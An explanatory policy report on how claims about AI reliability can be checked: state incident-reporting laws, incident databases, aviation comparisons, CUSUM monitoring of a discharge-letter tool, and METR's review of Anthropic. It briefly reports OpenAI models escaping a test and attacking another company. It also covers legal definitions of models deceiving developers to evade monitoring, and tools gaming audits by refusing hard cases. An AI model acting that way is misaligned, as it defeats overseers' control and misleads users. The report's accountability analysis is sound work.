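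### Why California and New York leave out ordinary errors

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, address a different problem from everyday reliability. Both cover developers of frontier models, which New York defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Training a sepsis alarm or a plate reader is unlikely to take nearly that much computation.

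Developers must report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues list the four types in California's law, which New York has adopted:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
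- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. Behaviour during a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) puts New York's threshold for a single incident at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

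If a chatbot gave thousands of people the wrong dose of a medicine and 60 of them died, its developer would probably not have to report it under either law. Neither law lists wrong answers as a route to catastrophe, and the developer would not have lost control of the model. The deaths might also count as many separate incidents rather than one. Invented court cases, deleted databases and faulty medical notes are even further from the threshold. A year without reports could therefore occur with almost any rate of ordinary errors.

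The Hugging Face break-in shows how high the threshold is. OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked another company, but California's SB 53 did not cover the incident, as Pho reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The law's definition counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the incident, according to Constantin in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

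The two states differ more in their procedures. California's deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and reports normally go to the state's emergency services office. New York's deadline is 72 hours. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Its attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

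New York's incident reports are exempt from its public records law. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That could help officials notice a pattern, but it would not help customers or researchers check a reliability claim.

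These limits can be reasonable, since a law about catastrophes doesn't need to cover small errors, and a few urgent reports are easier to act on than thousands of minor ones. But a clean record under SB 53 or the RAISE Act isn't evidence that a vendor's product is accurate.

### What the press-based databases count

For most AI products, the only public record of incidents comes from the news. Human editors at the AI Incident Database review news articles and public submissions and group those about the same event. They include near misses as well as harm. The OECD monitor collects news articles largely automatically, so it covers more events but also contains more duplicates and more articles about general trends.

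Even careful editors struggle to decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) uses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could count as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Its start date is also unclear, because nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. A chatbot error that affects thousands of people creates the same difficulty.

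A rising total can therefore reflect wider use, more press coverage or a change in how editors group events. In Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm, the number of US entries in the OECD monitor that matched their search rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

In 2024, an estimated 4 million conversations involved a US user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of them, or 60 percent. In 2025, there were an estimated 12 million such conversations and 4 million bad responses, or 33 percent. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds while the rate fell by almost half. The nearly tenfold rise in database entries, taken alone, would have suggested that chatbots were becoming far more dangerous.

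These estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues had no direct count of the conversations and applied OpenAI's published figures to all chatbots. Their uncertainty analysis gives a 59 percent chance that the risk per conversation fell while use grew, and a 32 percent chance that the data support no conclusion. The estimates also show how much outsiders depend on vendors. To turn press reports into a rate, the researchers needed a company's own figures for how often people discussed suicide and how well its models responded.

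### Does silence mean that nobody was monitoring?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to ask whether companies monitor their products as the EU AI Act requires. They selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 and used software to search the reports for signs of monitoring. They found no evidence of monitoring in 77.1 percent of the incidents and classified those as non-compliant.

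The finding about the public record is useful, but it is weak evidence of non-compliance. Journalists writing about a wrongful arrest or a dangerous chatbot have little reason to describe the company's monitoring system. If half of the companies monitored their products and press reports mentioned this in a fifth of those cases, signs of monitoring would appear in 10 percent of all incidents. Mumtaz and colleagues' results imply that 45 of the 480 incidents, or 9.4 percent, had at least partial evidence of monitoring. Their data are therefore compatible with half of the companies monitoring their products, and also with almost none doing so.

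The companies also had no such duty at the time. The incidents come from around the world and predate the EU's high-risk rules, which start in December 2027. At most, the study can show whether companies were already doing what the law will require of some of them.

The study also treats missing information inconsistently. For EU data protection law, it put 92.2 percent of the relevant incidents in a separate category for insufficient evidence. It is unclear why missing information should usually count as insufficient evidence under that law but as non-compliance under the AI Act.

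Another of the study's results is partly circular. Among the 24 incidents that companies detected themselves, 87.5 percent showed full or partial compliance with the EU monitoring rule, compared with 5.3 percent of the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest internal monitoring may improve compliance, but they judged compliance partly by how the incident was detected, so incidents that companies found themselves were already more likely to count as compliant. They acknowledge that the group of 24 is small and that problems companies fix quietly may never reach the database.

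Mumtaz and colleagues argue more convincingly that missing documentation weakens public accountability, no matter why it is missing. Regulators could find out how many companies really monitor their products by inspecting the monitoring files for a random sample of high-risk systems, including those with no known incidents.

### What aviation does better

US aviation keeps confidential reports of near misses separate from accident investigations. Pilots and other staff can report a near miss to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and removes details that identify the reporter. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since the 1970s, and Wei and Heim found that these reports revealed hazards that no other source had shown.

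The National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of accidents but cannot regulate or fine airlines. Companies and outside experts can take part in its investigations, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Separating investigation from enforcement avoids the conflict between learning and punishment, because the investigators who need honest answers don't impose penalties.

Near misses are valuable because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that they can be up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. If an airline industry has four accidents one year and two the next, the difference could easily be luck. If reported near misses fall from 1,200 to 600, luck can't explain the drop, although people may have become less willing to report. A count of voluntary reports is still not a rate, but investigators can use it to decide where to look.

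The comparison with aviation works fairly well for driverless taxis because there are only a few operators, they can record their mileage, and their cars have cameras. Before a bystander filmed a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus, a confidential reporting system might have collected reports of such incidents from Waymo's remote staff.

Aviation-style voluntary reporting works less well for most other AI products. A pilot usually knows that two planes came too close, but a nurse can't see that a sepsis model has failed to raise an alert. The same language model may also be used in a law firm, a clinic and a warehouse, so no single profession will recognise all its failures. Some of aviation's voluntary programmes depend on trade unions, which AI companies mostly lack. AI companies also compete hard with one another and have been reluctant to share technical details.

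US railways tried to copy ASRS with a confidential system that NASA also ran, but largely failed. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it wasn't working. Good confidentiality rules are therefore not enough if companies see no benefit in taking part. The close cooperation that aviation relies on also carries a risk, because an AI regulator that depends on companies' goodwill may become reluctant to challenge them.

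### The case against wider duties

Companies reasonably object to the cost of reporting more, especially when rules overlap. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. A duty to report every error would also be impractical for a widely used chatbot. If it answers a billion questions a day and gets one in 10,000 seriously wrong, its maker would have to file 100,000 reports a day for those errors alone, assuming it could find them.

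This is a good argument against reporting every error, but not against reporting serious harm or total use. Wei and Heim cite a study that found requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 percent on average. Wei and Heim did not weigh the total costs of AI incident reporting against its benefits, so how broad the duty should be remains an open question.

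Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold some facts than others. A detailed report of a security flaw could help an attacker, and a crash description could reveal how a company's software makes decisions. But competitors can learn almost nothing about how a product works from the number of miles driven or scans read. They might use these figures to judge how fast a company is growing, but regulators could reduce that harm by publishing them a few months late. Waymo publishes its mileage and still leads its market.

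Fear of lawsuits can make incident records less complete. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 percent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies may also write less down if they expect the documents to be used against them. But protecting all incident reports would go too far, because injured people sometimes need them to prove what happened. Aviation protects voluntary reports of near misses but keeps accident reports compulsory, and AI regulators could do the same.

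Reporting rules can make the companies that search hardest for problems seem less safe than their competitors, and this is the most important objection to using incident records to compare products. Suppose company A has 100 incidents and finds 90 of them, while company B has 200 over the same amount of use and finds 60. The public record will make A look 50 percent more dangerous than B, although B is twice as dangerous. The same problem may affect Tesla's crash count, because its cars transmit crash data.

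Keeping the reports secret would protect A's reputation but also hide B's failures. A better remedy is to penalise late and missing reports rather than high counts, and to check a sample of each company's reports against police, hospital or insurance records. In this example, a thorough check would show that B had missed 70 percent of its incidents and A only 10 percent.

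## How could independent field monitoring hold claims to account?

Incident reports depend on somebody noticing a failure and passing it on. Independent field monitoring avoids this problem by checking a random sample of a product's ordinary output, whether or not anyone has complained. The statistics are simple, and factories have used them for decades. The harder parts are getting access to the outputs and making sure a bad result has consequences for the vendor.

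### From an advertised figure to a weekly check

Suppose a vendor sells hospitals a tool that drafts discharge letters and claims an error rate of 2 percent. Nobody can test this claim until the hospital and the vendor agree on what counts as an error. A testable version would be "no more than 2 percent of drafts contain a mistake that would make the letter unsafe to send". The agreement should include borderline examples, because changing the standard raised the measured error rate of the same AI scribe notes from 28 to 97 percent.

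The hospital then needs a complete list of the drafts, preferably from its own computer system. The total number of drafts is the exposure, and auditors draw their sample from the list. It should include drafts that doctors threw away, since those may be the worst. If the tool writes 5,000 drafts a week, an error rate of 2 percent means 100 faulty drafts, and 4 percent means 200.

Each week a computer picks 100 drafts at random after the tool has written them, so the vendor can't give the audited drafts special treatment. The auditors judge the original drafts, because the claim is about the tool. A separate sample of signed letters would show how many errors the doctors miss.

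The reviewers should not know whether the tool or a doctor wrote a letter, so the auditors mix in some that doctors wrote. Two reviewers judge each letter separately, and a third settles disagreements. The auditors also plant known errors to find out how many the reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 80 percent of errors, a tool with a true error rate of 3 percent will appear to have a rate of 2.4 percent.

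Before the first sample is taken, the hospital and the vendor also put in writing the rule for raising an alarm, what happens after an alarm, and a promise to publish the results whatever they are. If they wait until the results are in, the side that dislikes the results will argue for a different rule.

### A running check on the 2 percent claim

If monitors raise an alarm whenever a week's sample contains more than two errors, luck alone will cause false alarms in 32 percent of weeks, even if the claim is true. Waiting for five errors reduces this to 5 percent of weeks, but the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would still be 93 percent.

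A better rule carries evidence over from one week to the next. The score starts at zero. Each week the auditors add the number of errors in the 100 drafts and subtract 3, and if the result is negative they set it back to zero:

new score = max(0, old score + errors − 3)

Monitors keep a running score of errors. Each week they add the number of new errors and subtract 3, resetting the score to zero if it turns negative, and they raise an alarm when it reaches 7. They subtract 3 because it lies between the two errors a week expected under the claim and the four expected if the error rate has doubled. The score therefore tends to stay near zero while the claim is true, and to rise by about one a week after a doubling. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart.

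Suppose the vendor updates the software after week 3:

| Week | Errors in 100 drafts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 (alarm) |

No single week proves much, but the six weeks after the update add up to an alarm.

If the true error rate stays at 2 percent, this rule produces a false alarm once every 1,016 weeks on average, or about 20 years. If the rate rises to 4 percent, the alarm comes after 7 weeks on average, when the auditors have read about 720 drafts. A rise to 3 percent takes about 25 weeks to detect. A rule that triggered an alarm only after eight or more errors in a single week would have almost the same false-alarm rate, but would take 21 weeks on average to detect the rise to 4 percent.

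Anyone can reproduce these averages from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of errors in 100 drafts. Those chances determine how likely a score from 0 to 6 is to move to any other score in a week. Solving the resulting equations gives the expected number of weeks until the score reaches 7.

The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that reviewers judge correctly. If reviewers wrongly flag one in 100 good drafts, a tool with a true error rate of 2 percent will appear to have a rate of almost 3 percent, and the rule will trigger against an honest vendor after about half a year. The vendor should therefore be able to challenge individual judgements, with each challenge decided by a reviewer who doesn't know which side raised it.

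An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove the claim wrong. Data from the weeks that triggered it also give a poor estimate of the new error rate, because the auditors stopped counting when the score was high, so they should draw a fresh sample. If they found 40 errors in 1,000 new drafts, the 95 percent interval would run from 2.9 to 5.4 percent, which excludes the claimed 2 percent.

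The published results should include the weeks without an alarm, because a year without any can support the vendor's claim. If the auditors found 104 errors in 5,200 drafts, the true error rate would probably be between 1.6 and 2.4 percent, which is much better evidence than a reference to "internal testing".

This method is too slow to test claims about very rare errors. A hospital reviewing 100 summaries a week would need 58 years to review the 300,000 required to test Pieces Technologies' claim about severe hallucinations. Many hospitals would have to pool their reviews, or the company would have to advertise a claim that a customer can check.

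### Judging trends when nobody can take a sample

Outsiders often can't see a product's outputs. For such cases, Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that uses public data to estimate whether a type of harm is getting better or worse. It begins with a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. For the invented tool, the question would be "Among discharge letters that the tool drafts, how many contain an unsafe mistake per week?"

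The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or, if those are lacking too, asks experts for a plausible range. The conclusion gets the confidence level of the weaker estimate, so it stays low if exposure is a guess, even when the data on harm is excellent.

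Comparing the two trends gives one of four categories:

| Category | Exposure | Harm per use | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep monitoring in case the safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still affected |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the current approach |

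A fifth outcome, "unclassifiable", means that the data are too thin for a verdict. To decide how often that applies, the analyst gives each estimate a margin of uncertainty and runs many simulations. A run counts as unclassifiable if either trend changes by less than about 5 percent. In the study of chatbots and self-harm, the margins were a factor of two for the harm estimates and 1.5 for the exposure estimates. The simulations most often gave "mitigating", with only a 10 percent chance of "escalating", but the margins were rough judgements, so these results are rough too.

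The method produced no verdict on cyberattacks or deepfake scams because nobody knows how many attempts there are. Attackers don't announce them, and failed ones go unreported. For fraud with cloned voices, Mengesha and colleagues could reach a verdict only by dividing by the whole population at risk instead of the number of people targeted, which they consider a weak measure. Publishing a result of "unclassifiable" is useful because it shows regulators which data to collect and keeps analysts from treating missing reports as evidence of safety.

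Comparing two periods makes the method less sensitive to steady underreporting. If a database captures one incident in ten in both years, the trend will still be right. But the trend doesn't show whether a vendor's claimed error rate is accurate. A tool whose error rate fell from 8 to 6 percent would show improvement even if its vendor claimed a rate of 2 percent. The word "mitigating" can also mislead, since the estimated number of bad chatbot responses rose while the rate fell. The method is therefore better suited to deciding what regulators should investigate than to judging a product.

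### What hospitals and the FDA are doing

Hospitals are well placed to monitor AI products because they hold both the outputs and the patients' records. Tests of Epic's sepsis models at Michigan and three other health systems show what hospitals with their own researchers can do. However, most of these tests covered a fixed period, and a result from one year is weak evidence of how the next software version will perform. Hospitals could turn these tests into monitoring by repeating the calculation every month.

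A hospital monitoring a warning tool has to check a sample of alerts to find false ones, and also review patients who became ill to find cases the tool missed or flagged too late. Running the tool silently before staff see its alerts, as researchers did in Boston, helps by giving a baseline from before the alerts could change patients' treatment.

A national effort is only beginning. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on medical device safety, has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on November 18, 2026, and said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals, so it is too early to judge the plan.

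ECRI has also extended its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. The network and the FDA project would complement each other because staff can report a sudden or strange failure at once, while repeated measurement across hospitals can detect a gradual loss of accuracy that no one notices at the bedside.

Schabacker advised hospitals to decide, before buying a tool, who has the authority to act when it fails. Health Data Management divides this into three decisions: who can override the tool immediately, who can suspend it across a unit, and who can declare it safe to use again. Schabacker also doubted that human review gives much protection unless the hospital checks the reviewers. Requiring a doctor to look at every X-ray doesn't show how often a quick glance catches a serious mistake, but a hospital could measure this directly by planting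 errors.

The FDA has asked for ideas on monitoring but has not yet set rules. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and invited comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Patients, health care providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

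*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI by autumn 2027. The agency also intends to finish its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which it published in draft in January 2025. FDA guidance generally doesn't bind companies, so hospitals that want monitoring data soon will have to ask for it in their contracts.

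### METR's check on Anthropic

AI laboratories also make claims about themselves that outsiders can't test with public data. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This claim is a good test of whether an outsider with inside access can correct a company's account, although it concerns the company's own progress rather than how reliable its products are for customers.

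METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, read Anthropic's public report, a private version of it and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions and reports that, in the private one, Anthropic put its central estimate of the acceleration factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

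The public sentence was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. Those details mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

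In a second document, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was not unanimous, and said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This later estimate can't by itself refute a statement from August, so the comparison between the public and private reports is stronger evidence. On November 10 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

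The public has to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, and co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports METR's view that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". By contrast, anyone can repeat most of the calculation behind Waymo's crash figures.

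METR's terms of access at Anthropic have improved over the year. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Under the newer arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has access similar to an employee's.

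*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the employee-level access covers six independent researchers. Anthropic can no longer veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. However, Anthropic could redact anything not already public from the two November documents, so they don't show how well the narrower terms will work.

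To METR's credit, access doesn't guarantee its approval. In May 2026 METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's February risk report, saying that a staff survey in it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### The auditors promised to the White House

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to bring in outside auditors when they signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

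The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have now accepted. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

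These commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have to hire them a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against. None of the dated commitments includes publishing the findings or measuring how often products fail in use. An audit could therefore confirm that a company has the controls it promised without giving a hospital or law firm an error rate for the product.

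### What gives a finding force

A published alarm may embarrass a vendor, but a customer that has already paid needs something stronger. The main options work at different stages:

| Lever | Who can use it | What they need | What they can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising law | FTC or a state attorney general | A specific claim that lacks support | An order to stop the claim or prove it | Cannot easily reach vague claims |
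| Purchase contract | The customer | An agreed measure and a right to audit | A refund, repairs or cancellation | Binds the vendor to one customer |
| Insurance | The insurer | Claims and exposure data | A higher premium or no cover | Ignores harm that nobody claims for |
| Recall or suspension | A regulator, the maker or the customer | Evidence of a defect or danger | An end to use until the maker fixes it | Too drastic for a small shortfall |

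Advertising law is the most direct way to deal with a false accuracy figure. The FTC order that settled the case over Workado's AI-text detector requires the company to have and keep evidence for its accuracy claims. If a vendor can't support its own figure, a regulator doesn't have to prove the true error rate. But the order included no fine and came after customers had bought the product. A vague claim such as "industry-leading" would have been harder to challenge.

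Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies requires the company to define any performance measure it advertises and disclose how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor to support the figure. The settlement did not establish how often the software invents facts, but a hospital that knows the definition of "severe" and the counting method can repeat the test on its own notes. Regulators could ask every vendor for the same disclosure before a dispute arises.

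Under a contract, a customer can act sooner than a regulator because it doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the law. The contract for the discharge letter tool could let the hospital audit 100 drafts a week and return to the previous software version after an alarm. If a fresh sample confirmed the problem, the hospital would pay less until the vendor fixed it, and could leave after three months. The contract should also require the vendor to announce every software update, and allow the hospital to publish the results, since future customers might not otherwise learn about them.

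A badly written performance measure can make a contract worse than useless, as in New York, where false alerts raised ShotSpotter's score. Ontario's purchase of AI scribes failed at an earlier stage, because accuracy carried so little weight in the choice of products. Small clinics have little bargaining power against a large vendor, but they could buy together and insist on one standard clause.

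Insurers have reason to doubt a vendor's figures because their own money is at stake. Insurance works best where accidents lead to claims and the insurer can measure exposure, as in Swiss Re's study of Waymo. But a wrong diagnosis in an AI-drafted note may lead to a claim against the doctor, and the insurer may never learn that software wrote the note. Insurers could ask on the claim form whether an AI tool was involved. They tend to keep their data private, though, so the public may learn little even from an accurate price.

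A recall or suspension protects people fastest, but whoever orders one needs evidence of danger, not just of exaggeration. California had such evidence against Cruise after its car dragged a pedestrian. A discharge letter tool with a 4 percent error rate instead of the claimed 2 percent might still be better than tired doctors, so switching it off could do harm. Customers can also act without a regulator, as Michigan's hospital did when it turned off its sepsis alerts. They can cancel the contract if the law or the terms allow it, as some schools could after the Evolv settlement.

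These measures are most effective together. A contract can require monitoring, and a regulator can then use the data to test advertised claims, while an insurer can use it to set premiums.

### Privacy, cost, paid auditors and gaming

Monitoring requires more people to read sensitive records. Reviewers need the patient's notes to check a discharge letter and a recording of the consultation to check an AI scribe. Hospitals can reduce the privacy risk by using their own staff as reviewers under outside supervision, and by publishing only totals. It is a harder problem if a vendor deletes recordings to protect privacy, because nobody can then compare the scribe's note with what the patient said. Keeping a small random sample of recordings for a few weeks, with consent, would solve most of this problem. Patients who refuse may differ from those who agree, so auditors should publish the refusal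 rate.

The time that reviews take is a serious objection for small customers. If a review takes ten minutes, one reviewer needs about 17 hours a week to read 100 drafts, and a second reviewer doubles that. This is a modest burden for a hospital with 5,000 drafts a week but an unreasonable one for a clinic with 50. However, the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size and hardly on the number of drafts it represents, so fifty clinics with the same tool could review two drafts each a week and pool the results. Pooling would hide a fault that affected only one clinic, so each clinic should still report unusual failures.

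AI reviewers could reduce the cost further, but they call for caution because the same model's error count in the work on scribes depended heavily on its instructions. A sensible compromise is to have a model search every draft in the sample and people judge what it finds, along with some drafts in which it found nothing.

Auditors who depend on a vendor for income may avoid displeasing it. SoundThinking paid for the audit that supported its 97 percent figure, and the auditor accepted the company's own way of counting errors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering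 with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but Chan and Huamani note that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A company could withdraw both after a critical report, so changing who pays solves only part of the problem. Vendors could pay into a common fund, and a regulator or a group of customers could assign auditors for a fixed term, with the right to publish. Vendors would then have much less influence through their payments, because they could neither choose nor dismiss their auditors.

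Vendors will also learn to do well on whatever the auditors measure. The maker of the discharge letter tool could lower its error rate by having the tool refuse to draft letters for complicated patients, the ones doctors most need help with. The tool could also write vaguer letters, with fewer statements that can be wrong. Auditors should therefore publish the share of letters the tool refused to draft, and count missing information as an error. They can keep the date and content of each sample secret, but not the scoring rule, because a vendor can't respond fairly to an alarm without knowing how the score works.

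A vendor could also ask to reset the score to zero after every software update, arguing that earlier errors came from the old version. If updates were monthly, a doubling of the error rate would usually go undetected, because the alarm takes seven weeks on average. The contract should allow a reset only after the auditors have tested the new version on a fresh sample.
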